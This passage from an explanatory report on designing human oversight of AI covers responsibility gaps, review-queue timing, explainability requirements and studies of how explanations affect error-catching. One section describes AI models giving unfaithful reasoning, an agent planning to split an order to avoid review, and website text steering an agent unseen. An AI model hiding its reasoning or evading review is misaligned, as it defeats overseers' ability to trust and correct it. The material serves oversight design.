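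The evidence for the template is thin so far. Groups of co-authors completed it for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology, and reported that it revealed dependencies they might have overlooked, but they did not compare teams that used it with teams that didn't. They also found that good answers needed people with different kinds of expertise, including some who do the job in question. This seems right, because a developer working alone would have to guess how long a hiring manager spends on each applicant.

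### Finding people who answer for what they cannot control

The two overseers in the hiring case illustrate a responsibility gap, in which nobody clearly answers for an outcome, or somebody answers for it without enough knowledge or control. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for finding such gaps in software built on generative AI. Its example is a law firm's AI assistant, which flags risky clauses in draft contracts and proposes revisions. A paralegal checks the suggestions, and a senior lawyer supervises the process.

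The first step is to classify the system by how often people can intervene and how much of its reasoning they can see. This gives four patterns. In "co-generation", the user steers a system that explains itself, such as a writing assistant. In "blind steering", the user frequently steers an opaque system. In "review and approve", people check understandable output afterwards. The contract assistant fits the fourth pattern, "autonomous generation", because it does most of its analysis alone and its advice is hard to trace to legal rules. Analysts can add other factors, in this case the high stakes of a legal contract.

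In the second step, analysts classify each person by their authority and how they work. The paralegal is a reviewer and the lawyer is a coordinator; the other possible roles are operator, maintainer and auditor. In the third step, analysts pair the system's pattern with each role and look up the likely gap in a table of 20 combinations. The paralegal has an accountability gap because they approve revisions without the evidence to judge them. The lawyer has an ownership gap because responsibility is spread over several people and none of them clearly claims it.

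The fourth step is to turn each gap into a goal, identify what could prevent people from reaching it, and derive requirements for both the system and the person. The assistant must show sources, confidence indicators and a short summary of its reasoning for each revision, and the paralegal must verify that adequate evidence supports the revision before approving it. The assistant must also keep detailed logs, which the lawyer must audit periodically.

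The best part of the method is that it pairs each of the paralegal's duties with the feature needed to perform it, which makes a duty without such a feature easy to notice. The resulting requirements still aren't testable, because nobody has defined "adequate" evidence or "periodic" audits. A testable version could give the paralegal 100 suggested revisions, ten of which cite a source that does not support them, and require the paralegal to reject at least nine of those ten. The lawyer's gap is also only partly closed, because auditing logs does not settle who is responsible for a bad clause. Analysts also have to check the lookup table against the actual job. Its entry for a reviewer of an autonomous system describes someone with no authority to modify the results, but the paralegal in the example can modify them.

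Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 participants, 17 of them computer science students. Each wrote requirements for one hospital system with a standard method and for another with the same method plus the gap analysis. Two experts then rated the requirements on a five-point scale without knowing which method had produced them. With the gap analysis, the average for consistency rose from 3.67 to 4.46, and so did the average for how clearly the documents linked requirements to the reasons for them. The average for completeness barely changed, from 3.63 to 3.67. The gap analysis added about a minute and a half to a half-hour task.

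These results are modest, and the study's design weakens them further. Every participant used the standard method first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The near-zero result for completeness matters most for oversight, where missing a gap altogether is the serious mistake. The method seems to help analysts organise the problems they have found more than find new ones, and nobody in the study applied it to a real project.

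### An invented example: 240 head scans a day

The fifth step, comparing times, needs arithmetic. In this invented example, a hospital runs a tool that checks 240 head CT scans a day for bleeding. The tool is wrong on 5% of them, or 12 scans, including both false flags and missed bleeds.

If a radiologist spends four minutes checking each of the day's 240 results, the work takes 16 hours, which fills two eight-hour shifts without a break. That is 80 minutes of checking for every wrong result. If the hospital budgets for only one shift, each result gets two minutes, and any trial of the design has to run at that speed.

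The most dangerous case is a missed bleed. The scan has no flag, so it stays in the queue while the patient may receive a blood thinner that worsens the bleeding. Suppose serious harm follows 60 minutes after the scan. The first design leaves the scan in the ordinary queue, and the second uses an alert to move it forward.

| Stage | Ordinary queue | With an alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scan waits for a radiologist | 35 min | 10 min |
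| The radiologist notices that the result looks wrong | 5 min | 5 min |
| The radiologist interprets the scan | 10 min | 10 min |
| The radiologist corrects the report and reaches the treating doctor, who changes the treatment | 15 min | 15 min |
| Total | 65 min | 40 min |

(Four minutes is the average over all scans. A suspected missed bleed takes longer.)

The first design fails by five minutes, even if the radiologist makes no mistakes. Faster reading alone could barely fix this, and more training probably wouldn't. The second design leaves 20 minutes to spare.

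The alert needs a cue that is independent of the tool's own finding, since the tool detected no bleed. For example, the system could raise an alert whenever the tool finds nothing but the referring doctor has noted a sudden severe headache, a loss of consciousness or blood-thinning medication. A patient with a missed bleed and none of these would still wait 35 minutes, so the team has to treat that case as a separate scenario.

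Queues also behave in a way that averages hide. Besanson uses a standard model in which cases arrive at random at an average rate *λ* and each of *c* reviewers can finish *μ* cases an hour. The expected wait is

*W* = *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*)

where *P* is the probability that a new case has to wait at all. At four minutes a scan, one radiologist can finish 15 an hour. With the daily average of 10 arrivals an hour, *P* is 10/15 and the wait is 8 minutes. At 13.5 an hour, on a busy evening, it is 36 minutes, and at 14 it is 56. A second radiologist would cut the 36 minutes to about one. The hospital's 35-minute queue could therefore come from a modest rise in arrivals, and a trial on a quiet morning would miss it.

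Besanson concludes that a team must consider how many people it has when deciding what to send them. If the expected wait exceeds the time in which someone can still undo the action, the check is too slow. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because it considers only the wait. The hospital's first design would pass, since 35 minutes is well under 60, even though the other three stages push the total over the limit. The expected wait is also only an average. If waits averaged 10 minutes and followed an exponential distribution (many short waits and a few very long ones), about one scan in 20 would wait more than 30 minutes and miss the deadline despite the alert.

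### Choosing where people should intervene

A hospital in this position could put its radiologists in several places. *Multi-criteria decision analysis* is a family of methods for choosing between options that differ in several respects that people value differently. In a common version, a team scores each option on each criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, and adds up the results. *Navigating the Human-oversight Dilemma in AI-based Systems* (2025), a paper from a requirements-engineering workshop, proposes using it to decide where human intervention brings the most benefit while keeping the advantages of automation. The paper combines the analysis with an ontology, a structured description of the concepts involved and how they relate. The work is still in progress and has not yet been evaluated in the field.

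For such an analysis, the invented hospital's team might score each of three options from 0 to 10, once for harm avoided and once for staff time saved.

| Option | Harm avoided | Time saved | Total at weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total at weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check every scan, alerts first | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Check only flagged scans and alerts | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
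| Audit a sample once a week | 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

Moving a tenth of the weight from safety to staff time changes which option ranks first. The decision still depends on judgment, but the method shows which disagreement affects the result, so the hospital's managers and radiologists can argue about that weight openly.

A more serious drawback of adding up scores is that a strength on one criterion can offset a failure on another. If staff time carried 80% of the weight, the weekly audit would easily score highest, though it can't help any patient within 60 minutes. The team should therefore first discard every option that breaks a hard limit and score only what remains. This rules out the weekly audit as a defence against missed bleeds, though it may still be worth doing to find patterns.

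### Three finished requirements

Suppose the hospital decides to check every scan, starting with those that have alerts. The team can now write requirements such as the three below, each of which follows the vague version it replaces.

The first concerns missed bleeds. The vague version is "Radiologists shall review urgent scans promptly."

> When the tool finds no bleed but the referral mentions a sudden severe headache, a loss of consciousness or blood-thinning medication, the system shall alert the duty radiologist within one minute and move the scan to the top of the queue. The duty radiologist shall open at least 95% of these scans within 10 minutes. If nobody has opened a scan after 15 minutes, the system shall alert the second radiologist on call, who shall open it within another 10 minutes. In a trial with simulated patients, including nights and weekends, every correction shall reach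 the treating doctor early enough for them to change the treatment within 60 minutes of the scan.

The backup deadline follows from the time budget, since 15 minutes plus 10, plus 30 for the remaining stages, makes 55. Without the last sentence, a radiologist could satisfy the rule by opening a scan within 10 minutes, then read it half an hour later.

The second concerns wrong results in general, for which the vague version is "Radiologists shall check the tool's output critically."

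> Duty radiologists, averaging four minutes a scan, shall correct at least 90% of the tool's wrong results and wrongly change no more than 2% of its correct ones. The team shall test this on 2,400 past scans with known diagnoses, including 120 that the tool got wrong, and shall spread the scans over at least 20 ordinary shifts.

Before agreeing to these percentages, the hospital should see how many errors they would allow each day. On an average day, about one of the 12 wrong results would still get through, and radiologists could wrongly change four or five of the 228 correct ones. The total would fall from 12 errors a day to about six, most of them introduced by radiologists. Whether that is good enough depends on which errors remain, since an unnecessary second scan does much less harm than a missed bleed.

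The third concerns missing output. In their radiology case, Gaube and colleagues mention a failure in which images never reach the AI server. A scan the tool has not seen can then look the same as one on which it found nothing. A requirement such as "Staff shall monitor the tool and switch it off if necessary" gives staff no way to notice this.

> If the tool has returned no result five minutes after a scan ends, the system shall label the scan "not analysed". After three such scans in an hour, it shall alert the radiologist in charge of the shift. The radiologist may switch the tool off for the whole department without further approval, and shall restore the normal queue within 10 minutes. The team shall test this procedure by cutting the connection ten times without warning, and it shall work each time.

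Requirements this detailed take longer to write, the first numbers will often be wrong, and someone has to revisit them when staffing changes. But a radiologist who thinks 10 minutes is unrealistic at night can say so before the system goes live, which is harder to do when the requirement is just "promptly". The controls that Buscemi and colleagues list remain useful, because the backup alert does nothing if no second radiologist is on the rota.

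### When no person can react in time

Sometimes the total stays above the limit whatever the team does. Besanson's first two remedies are adding reviewers and escalating earlier. Escalating earlier gives people more time, but if it relies on a broader trigger, it also sends them more cases, which, in Besanson's own model, lengthens the queue. If half of the hospital's scans set off the alert, the fast lane would soon be as slow as the ordinary one.

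Another way is to hold the action until a person has reviewed it. The hospital could set its ordering system to withhold blood thinners until a radiologist has read the scan, so that a long queue delays the drug instead of letting it worsen a bleed. Besanson requires a default of this kind, in which the system treats an action as denied if no reviewer can respond in time. Approving by default would remove the human check when reviewers are busiest.

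Denial is safe only when waiting is safe. A patient whose stroke was caused by a clot may need a clot-dissolving drug quickly, and withholding it also does harm. Air traffic control has the same problem, because nobody can pause an aircraft in flight. Gaube and colleagues report that many air traffic organisations keep basic backup systems with just enough functions to land every aircraft as soon as possible.

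If harm comes too fast for a person to prevent it, the response has to be automatic, as Bainbridge advised. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, applies this rule to reactors and similar plants. Safety systems there should start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those of less than 30 minutes. By that standard, the ten minutes in the purchasing example would be far too short for a dangerous process, but they are acceptable there because delaying an order does no damage.

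An automatic response needs its own requirements and tests, and the overseers do their work before and after it. Insulin systems for people with type 1 diabetes often adjust the dose while the user sleeps. In the case Gaube and colleagues describe, clinicians choose the settings in advance and usually review the records every quarter, including reports of excessive automatic suspensions of insulin delivery.

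The last resort is to use the system less, or not at all. The hypothetical hospital might run its tool only on shifts with two radiologists. If the hospital has no working remedy for missed bleeds at night, it should record in its risk file that human oversight does not reduce that risk, so that nobody later lists the night radiologist as the safeguard.

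## Explainability requirements for overseers

A radiologist who opens a scan in time and has full authority to change the report can still approve a wrong result because nothing on the screen pointed to the error. Requirements engineers treat this as a problem of explainability, which *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines as a system's ability to provide information that helps a person understand it.

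In experiments, explaining an output helped people catch more wrong outputs for some tasks and some kinds of explanation, but made them more likely to accept a wrong output for others. A bare requirement to "explain the output" can therefore make oversight worse, contrary to what developers often assume.

### What an explainability requirement contains

Engineers distinguish functional requirements, which describe what a system does, such as flagging bleeds, from non-functional requirements, which describe qualities such as speed or security. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) added explainability to these qualities. They noted that people who demand explainability often don't make clear what they want, and they hoped for a standard process to certify it. Their template for a requirement, quoted in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*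 (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026), has blanks for who needs the explanation, in what context, what needs explaining and which aspect of it matters.

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, built on this template after reviewing 229 papers and holding two workshops with experts. They define a system as explainable if someone or something gives a particular person information that enables that person to understand a particular aspect of the system in a particular context. The explainer could be a trainer, a colleague or the system itself. The person has to understand the information, so a heat map that only developers can read doesn't make a program explainable to radiologists. Chazette and colleagues also list 57 other qualities that explainability can improve or worsen. For instance, an extra panel of reasons can make a screen harder to use.

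Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024) dispute this classification in *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, arguing that explainability is something a system must do. A team designing for oversight probably needs both views, because a tester can check within a minute that an explanation appears but has to run a trial with radiologists to find out whether they understand it.

Even understanding is not quite enough. A radiologist could understand perfectly well that the program reacted to a bright spot and still wrongly accept its flag. For an overseer, the requirement should therefore also name the decision that the explanation is meant to improve. A completed version for the bleed detector might look like this:

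| Part of the requirement | Entry for the bleed detector |
| --- | --- |
| What the system must explain | Why it flagged this scan |
| To whom | The duty radiologist |
| In which context | While reading the scan, with about four minutes to spend on it |
| By what means | An outline around the suspicious region on the original image |
| For which decision | Whether to keep or reject the flag |

Changing one entry usually changes the others. The hospital's safety officer, who decides whether to switch the program off, needs the rate of false flags for each scanner and would learn almost nothing from an outline on one image.

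### Finding out what overseers need

People are not very good at predicting which explanations they will use, so asking overseers may not be a reliable way to fill in such a table. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a "why-not mentality", in which users tend to say yes to any explanation offered because they see no disadvantage in having it.

The way a team asks about explainability needs also affects which ones it finds. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) compared 18 interviews, two focus groups of six people and a survey with 188 usable responses at a German IT consultancy whose staff use web-based personnel software. Participants who spoke freely before going through a checklist of common types of need named an average of 14.8 distinct needs each in interviews, 4.5 in the focus group and 1.9 in the survey. Interviewees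 who got the checklist at the start averaged 11.7. Interviews and the survey turned up mostly different needs, which is a reason to use both. But personnel software is very different from AI oversight, and given the why-not mentality, a longer list of needs isn't necessarily a better one.

Sporsem and colleagues followed a project at a Norwegian hospital for 18 months. The team had built a program that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. When the developers asked clinicians which explanations they would need, the clinicians couldn't say. The team then showed them predictions without explanations and watched what happened.

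The first prediction agreed with the clinicians' view, and they shrugged. For the second infant, the program gave a risk of 1% while the clinicians were slightly worried, and one of them asked to see what in the video had led to that prediction. Soon afterwards, the developers watched three clinicians settle a disagreement about another child by replaying a ten-second clip until all three saw the same sign. This gave the developers the idea for a graph showing the predicted risk for every five seconds of video, so that a clinician could replay the high-risk stretches and judge them. The developers had expected to need technical explanations of the model's inner workings, and were surprised that nobody asked for any.

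The graph was most useful for the eighth infant. The program estimated a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, while the clinicians judged the risk to be low. The lead clinician watched the video again and assessed the child's movements further. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely. Sporsem and colleagues propose the term "evaluative requirements" for features like this, which let experts compare an output with their own assessment.

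The study was small, with nine infants and three clinicians, who saw each prediction only after they had decided on treatment. It shows that the clinicians trusted and used the graph, but it does not show whether the graph would help them catch more wrong predictions. A false alarm could have prompted the same second look at the eighth infant.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Klünder's participants used the software for a few minutes before naming any needs, whereas the Norwegian clinicians had never used anything like the program when the developers first questioned them. A sensible procedure would be to let overseers work with a rough prototype, watch where they hesitate, and interview them afterwards. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people asked for insight into an AI's capabilities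 and decision process after spending 20 minutes checking its grading of student tests.

Turning such wishes into testable requirements is also difficult. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) had eight practitioners at Daimler Truck write explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature. The practitioners disagreed about what an explanation was and could not see how to make the requirements measurable. When validating the requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether the explanations would help anyone decide. The findings are preliminary, but other teams could easily make the same mistake.

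Obaidi and colleagues offer a guideline of ten properties for a well-written requirement, including clarity, completeness and verifiability, and a tool that uses a language model to apply them. The tool cut the average writing time from 1:51 to 1:25 minutes, but all six participants had already practised by writing by hand first. Eighteen developers saw no significant difference in quality. The guideline deliberately omits correctness, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement reflects what users need. A requirement could therefore satisfy all ten properties and still specify the wrong explanation.

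### Matching information to the decision

"Explanation" covers several kinds of information, and an overseer may need different ones for different decisions. The table uses the program that scores recorded job interviews as an example, and its figures are invented.

| Information | Example | Decision it supports | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system's limits | Scores are unreliable when the audio is poor | Whether to use the score for this applicant at all | Overseers may trust every case that is not on the list |
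| Confidence in this case | A score of 48, with a likely range of 35 to 61 | Which applicants to check first | The program can be confident and wrong |
| Reasons for this output | Three short answers lowered the score | Whether to keep or override the score | A fluent reason can make a wrong score look sound |
| Counterfactuals | With a corrected transcript, the score would be 61 | Whether the score depends on something irrelevant | The program's behaviour is no evidence of what the applicant deserves |
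| Source evidence | The recording, at the answers that lowered the score | Whether the facts behind the score are true | Links add credibility even if nobody opens them |
| Behaviour over many cases | Average scores by first language, month by month | Whether to pause or repair the program | An average can hide a small group, and cannot settle a single case |

The research reviewed in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives fairly good support for showing people a model's confidence. Several studies found that showing uncertainty helped people notice unreliable advice or made them less likely to rely on it too much. However, this directs attention to the cases where the model is unsure, and the most dangerous errors may not be among them. If the bleed detector gives a scan with a bleed a probability of 1%, sorting the least confident results first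 puts that scan at the bottom of the pile.

Counterfactuals, which describe how changing the input would change the output, are easy to misread. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, separate two abilities that explanations might improve: predicting what a model will do with other inputs, and judging whether a particular answer is right. A counterfactual mainly helps with prediction. A hiring manager who learns that a better transcript would add 13 points has good reason to distrust the score, but still has to watch the recording to know whether the applicant can do the job.

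Systemic oversight, as Gaube and colleagues call it, uses information about many cases. This information can be ambiguous. If hiring managers override only 1% of a program's scores, the program may be very accurate, or the managers may have stopped checking them.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

By 2023, a series of experiments had cast doubt on the hope that a wrong output would come with a visibly bad explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) summarises the main ones. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. Buçinca and colleagues tried making people think first, for example by delaying the explanation. People then accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer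 correct ones, and they performed best with the designs they liked least.

Language models have since made explanations much more fluent. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants saw a fictional AI's answer, with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources.

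| What people saw | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. The increase was larger for correct answers, so people with explanations did slightly better overall. If half of Theta's answers were wrong, their accuracy would rise from 44.5% to 47.7%. A company that measured only accuracy would miss that explanations made people worse at oversight, since the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 21.8% to 17.2%.

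Sources did better on both counts, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Opening sources may not fully explain the difference, because careful people are probably more likely to click. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which overseers can't count on. Participants accepted wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot.

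Another result suggests that visible contradictions in an explanation can help people notice a wrong answer. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Developers who edit explanations to read smoothly may be removing the best clue an overseer has that an answer is wrong.

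Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the task. They first gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their choice after each step. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after participants saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

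A second puzzle experiment had 20 people in each condition and used an AI that was wrong on four puzzles in ten. People who saw written explanations from a language model corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, while people who saw the probability of each option corrected 37.5%. The difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance, but a trial this small could also miss a real difference of that size.

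The results were quite different for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was again wrong on four questions in ten, and each row of the table describes 20 people.

| What people saw | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
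| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Here the AI's explanations helped people accept its correct answers and fix its wrong ones. With them, people answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for the AI alone. This contradicts the claim that explanations only persuade. Even so, people left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

Better models will not necessarily produce more useful explanations. Zhu and colleagues measure how well a justification helps a reader judge whether an answer is right. They sort answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer is correct and whether the reader judged it correctly before seeing the justification. They then take the reader's accuracy with the justification in each group and average the four figures:

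*v*<sub>bal</sub> = ¼ (*v*<sub>FP</sub> + *v*<sub>TN</sub> + *v*<sub>FN</sub> + *v*<sub>TP</sub>)

FP stands for wrong answers the reader first accepted, TN for wrong answers first rejected, FN for correct answers first rejected, and TP for correct answers first accepted. A reader who accepts everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.5 out of a possible 1, however accurate the model is.

On this measure, the more accurate of the seven models tested tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise. In one small model, the score for wrong answers that readers had first accepted fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after training on people's preferences between responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. Adding outside information, such as a fact check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same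 problem, helped, but rewriting justifications in another style or adding expressions of confidence didn't.

Most of the readers in this study were language models, which limits what we can conclude about human overseers. In a check with 19 students and 40 mathematics problems, the models agreed moderately well with people. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, so the justifications were little or no help to them.

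### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) offers a reason for these mixed results. An explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps a person verify the output, and most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. Spelling out the AI's reasoning is therefore not valuable in itself.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a closely related idea in five studies with 731 people. They argue that people decide, not necessarily consciously, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. If following an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many will skip it and accept the answer. In the experiments, people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

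Highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium mazes, but it led them to accept fewer in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Following a highlighted line and looking for a wall takes much less work than solving such a large maze alone. Written directions ("left, up, right") for medium mazes did not help, presumably because people had to trace them square by square. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct ones earned them more money.

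As a simplified example, suppose a share *p* of outputs is wrong, and approving a wrong one is as bad for the overseer as *L* minutes of extra work. A check that catches every error is then worth the overseer's time only if it takes less than *p* × *L* minutes. If 5% of outputs are wrong and *L* is 60, the limit is three minutes. If the system improves until only 1% are wrong, the limit drops to 36 seconds. An error may harm the patient far more than the radiologist, so the hospital would want longer checks than the radiologist has an incentive to make. Developers can narrow this gap by making checks faster.

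The argument fits several of the other findings. The Norwegian graph let clinicians replay the last 30 seconds of a video instead of all three minutes. A reader can check an explanation of a logic question against the text line by line, but has to match a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle to shapes. The argument doesn't explain why the experts' explanations of the logic questions helped less than the AI's, since they should have been just as easy to check.

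Errors in the maze were also easier to catch than they often are in real systems, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, only a quarter of the explanations for wrong answers had an obvious contradiction. An AI that misreads a contract can cite a real clause and interpret it plausibly but wrongly, and the paralegal then has to redo the legal work.

An explanation may also make only one kind of error quick to check. An outline on a head scan shows the radiologist where to look, so rejecting a false flag may take seconds. When the program misses a bleed, there is no outline, and the radiologist has to read the whole scan to find it. A team should therefore write separate explainability requirements for false flags and missed bleeds. For missed bleeds, it may conclude that no explanation of the program's output will help, and rely on other cues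 such as the patient's symptoms.

### An agent's account of its own work

Overseers can read the reasoning that many AI agents write out as they work, but this text may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe the process that produced the output. Kim and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation gives reasons why an answer is correct, which need not be the reasons why the model gave it.

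Zhu and colleagues cite two experiments from 2023 on this problem. Turpin and colleagues rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always A. Models then leaned towards A on new questions and justified their choices in writing without mentioning the pattern. Lanham and colleagues altered or cut short the written reasoning and found that, on some tasks, the final answer depended on it very little. Both experiments used models that are now old and tested them on questions rather than long pieces of work by agents. But Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, in which leading models had some special knowledge of their own behaviour and still did not turn it into justifications that people could verify. The text that users see may also leave out reasoning that the model used but the product hides.

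The faithfulness of an AI's explanation matters much more when an overseer has to approve an action than when the AI presents a mathematical proof. A reader can check each step of a proof without knowing how the AI found it. But suppose an AI purchasing agent proposes a €60,000 order and writes that it compared three suppliers and chose the cheapest. The procurement manager cannot redo the whole search, and the explanation would read the same if the agent had looked at only one quote.

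Here the better explanation is a record of what the agent did. The surrounding software should log this independently of the agent. Each statement in the summary could link to the logged action behind it, so the manager can easily check whether the agent opened all three quotes or only one. The log still can't show why the agent preferred one supplier. A line of text on that supplier's website could influence the choice without appearing in the agent's reasoning.

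Overseers should probably treat an agent's written reasoning as stronger evidence that something is wrong than that nothing is. If an agent writes that it plans to split an order to avoid review, the overseer has an excellent reason to stop it, but reasoning that looks harmless tells the overseer much less.

### An acceptance test for explanations

Developers can test an explanation by having overseers judge outputs that include known errors, with and without the explanation and with the same time for each case. The explanation passes if overseers catch more wrong outputs with it and do not reject more of the correct ones. Measuring both rates distinguishes overseers who have become better at recognising errors from those who have only become more willing to reject outputs.

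The explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment fail this test because people caught fewer errors with them, but the sources pass. Among the aids for logic questions, probabilities fail because people who saw them rejected more correct answers, although they also corrected more wrong ones. The AI's explanations pass easily on the logic questions but have not passed on visual puzzles, so a team can't assume that a result on one task holds for another.

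For the outlines on head scans, the requirement could read:

> When the tool flags a bleed, the system shall outline the suspicious region on the original image. In a trial with at least 40 radiologists, each shall read half of the flagged scans with outlines and half without, in random order and at the same average time per scan. With outlines, they shall reject at least 10 percentage points more of the false flags than without them, and at most 1 point more of the correct flags.

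The one-point margin is needed because no trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal. It would still allow radiologists to dismiss one more of every hundred real bleeds flagged, so a cautious hospital might want a smaller margin, which would take more scans to test. The team should repeat the comparison on unflagged scans, because radiologists used to outlines may read too quickly when they see none.

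Overseers' opinions of explanations cannot replace this test. Participants in a study by Kim and colleagues rated the justification for wrong answers at 2.8 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 5.5 with one. They also rated the explanations for correct answers at 5.5.

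## Designing the interface and the job with the people who oversee

An overseer can have a good explanation on the screen and still approve a wrong output, because forty more cases are waiting or because rejecting it means filling in a form. To prevent this, developers have to consider the whole interface and the job around it. They seldom do that job themselves, so they need a way to design both with the people who do.

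### The design cycle in ISO 9241-210

The usual reference for human-centred design is ISO 9241-210, part of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO confirmed in 2025. Human-centred design starts from the people who use a system and what they are trying to do. Many people call this user-centred design, but ISO prefers the wider term because a system also affects people who never use it, such as the patient whose scan a radiologist is reading.

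The cycle has four activities. The middle column lists some of ISO's example outputs, and the last column applies each activity to the program that flags bleeds on head scans.

| Activity | Typical outputs | For the bleed detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the context of use | Profiles of users, accounts of how they work now | Developers sit with radiologists on day and night shifts and note what interrupts them |
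| Specify what users require | A list of needs and the requirements that follow from them | Radiologists must be able to tell "no bleed found" from "not analysed" |
| Produce a design | Scenarios, paper sketches, working prototypes | The team mocks up two ways of marking a region and two ways of overriding it |
| Evaluate the design | Test reports, field reports, long-term monitoring | Radiologists read scans with each version, including scans the program got wrong |

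After an evaluation, the team goes back to whichever activity the results call into question. ISO holds that nobody can specify every detail of the interaction at the start, because many needs emerge only when people respond to a proposed solution. The Norwegian clinicians, for example, couldn't say which explanations they wanted until they had seen some predictions. ISO also advises developers to involve people who reflect the full range of users. In a hospital, that includes junior doctors on night shifts as well as the department head who argued for the purchase.

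The standard gives project managers an overview. It does not cover particular methods in detail, nor health and safety, so a team that follows it still has to set its own risk scenarios and pass marks for oversight.

### When the user's task is to supervise

ISO defines usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals, in a particular context, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Someone booking a train ticket usually gets all three or none, but an overseer can be efficient and satisfied without being effective. If an overseer approves every output within four seconds, an observer would notice the problem only if one of the outputs was wrong.

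An ordinary usability test can easily miss this. If 5% of a system's outputs are wrong, a session with 20 outputs will contain no wrong ones about 36% of the time. The team therefore has to add known errors to the session, as it would when testing an explanation.

Overseers also bring habits from the work that the system has taken over. A tutor who has graded tests for years may not know how to supervise a program that grades them.

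### Twelve graders who kept on grading

Faas and colleagues saw this in their co-design workshops, where future users help design a system. They recruited 12 people aged 20 to 32, in four groups of three. Two groups were computer science students and two were psychologists, mostly doctoral students. All had graded tests before, but almost none had used AI for it.

Each group met twice for two hours. In the first session, participants were told that university rules required a human to check an AI's grading, and they received a sample solution and two exercises with 41 student answers each. They had 20 minutes, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Afterwards, they discussed how they had approached the task and what they had needed. In the second session, each group designed its ideal interface on paper. Three researchers then analysed the recordings for recurring themes.

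Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They soon found this slow and pointless, and some reported feeling useless, bored or frustrated. On reflection, they preferred to check only some answers, but they disagreed about which. Some looked for points the AI had awarded wrongly, concentrating on unusual answers and those with full marks or none. Others looked for students whom the AI had failed unfairly, and some picked the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

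These choices let different errors through. One participant checked answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away. Another tried to save students from failing and enjoyed the work more, but this approach would miss most cases where the AI was too generous. The instructions didn't specify which errors mattered most, so participants decided for themselves. A team that has written down its risk scenarios can tell overseers what to look for, and should probably do so on the screen where they work.

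Faas and colleagues identified four needs from the discussions: to understand one's role, to understand the AI, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people. They compared these needs with SMART, a model from organisational psychology that describes good work as stimulating, allowing mastery and autonomy, involving relationships, and making tolerable demands. This comparison produced twelve design considerations.

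| Aspect of good work | What designers should consider | Example for the grading interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
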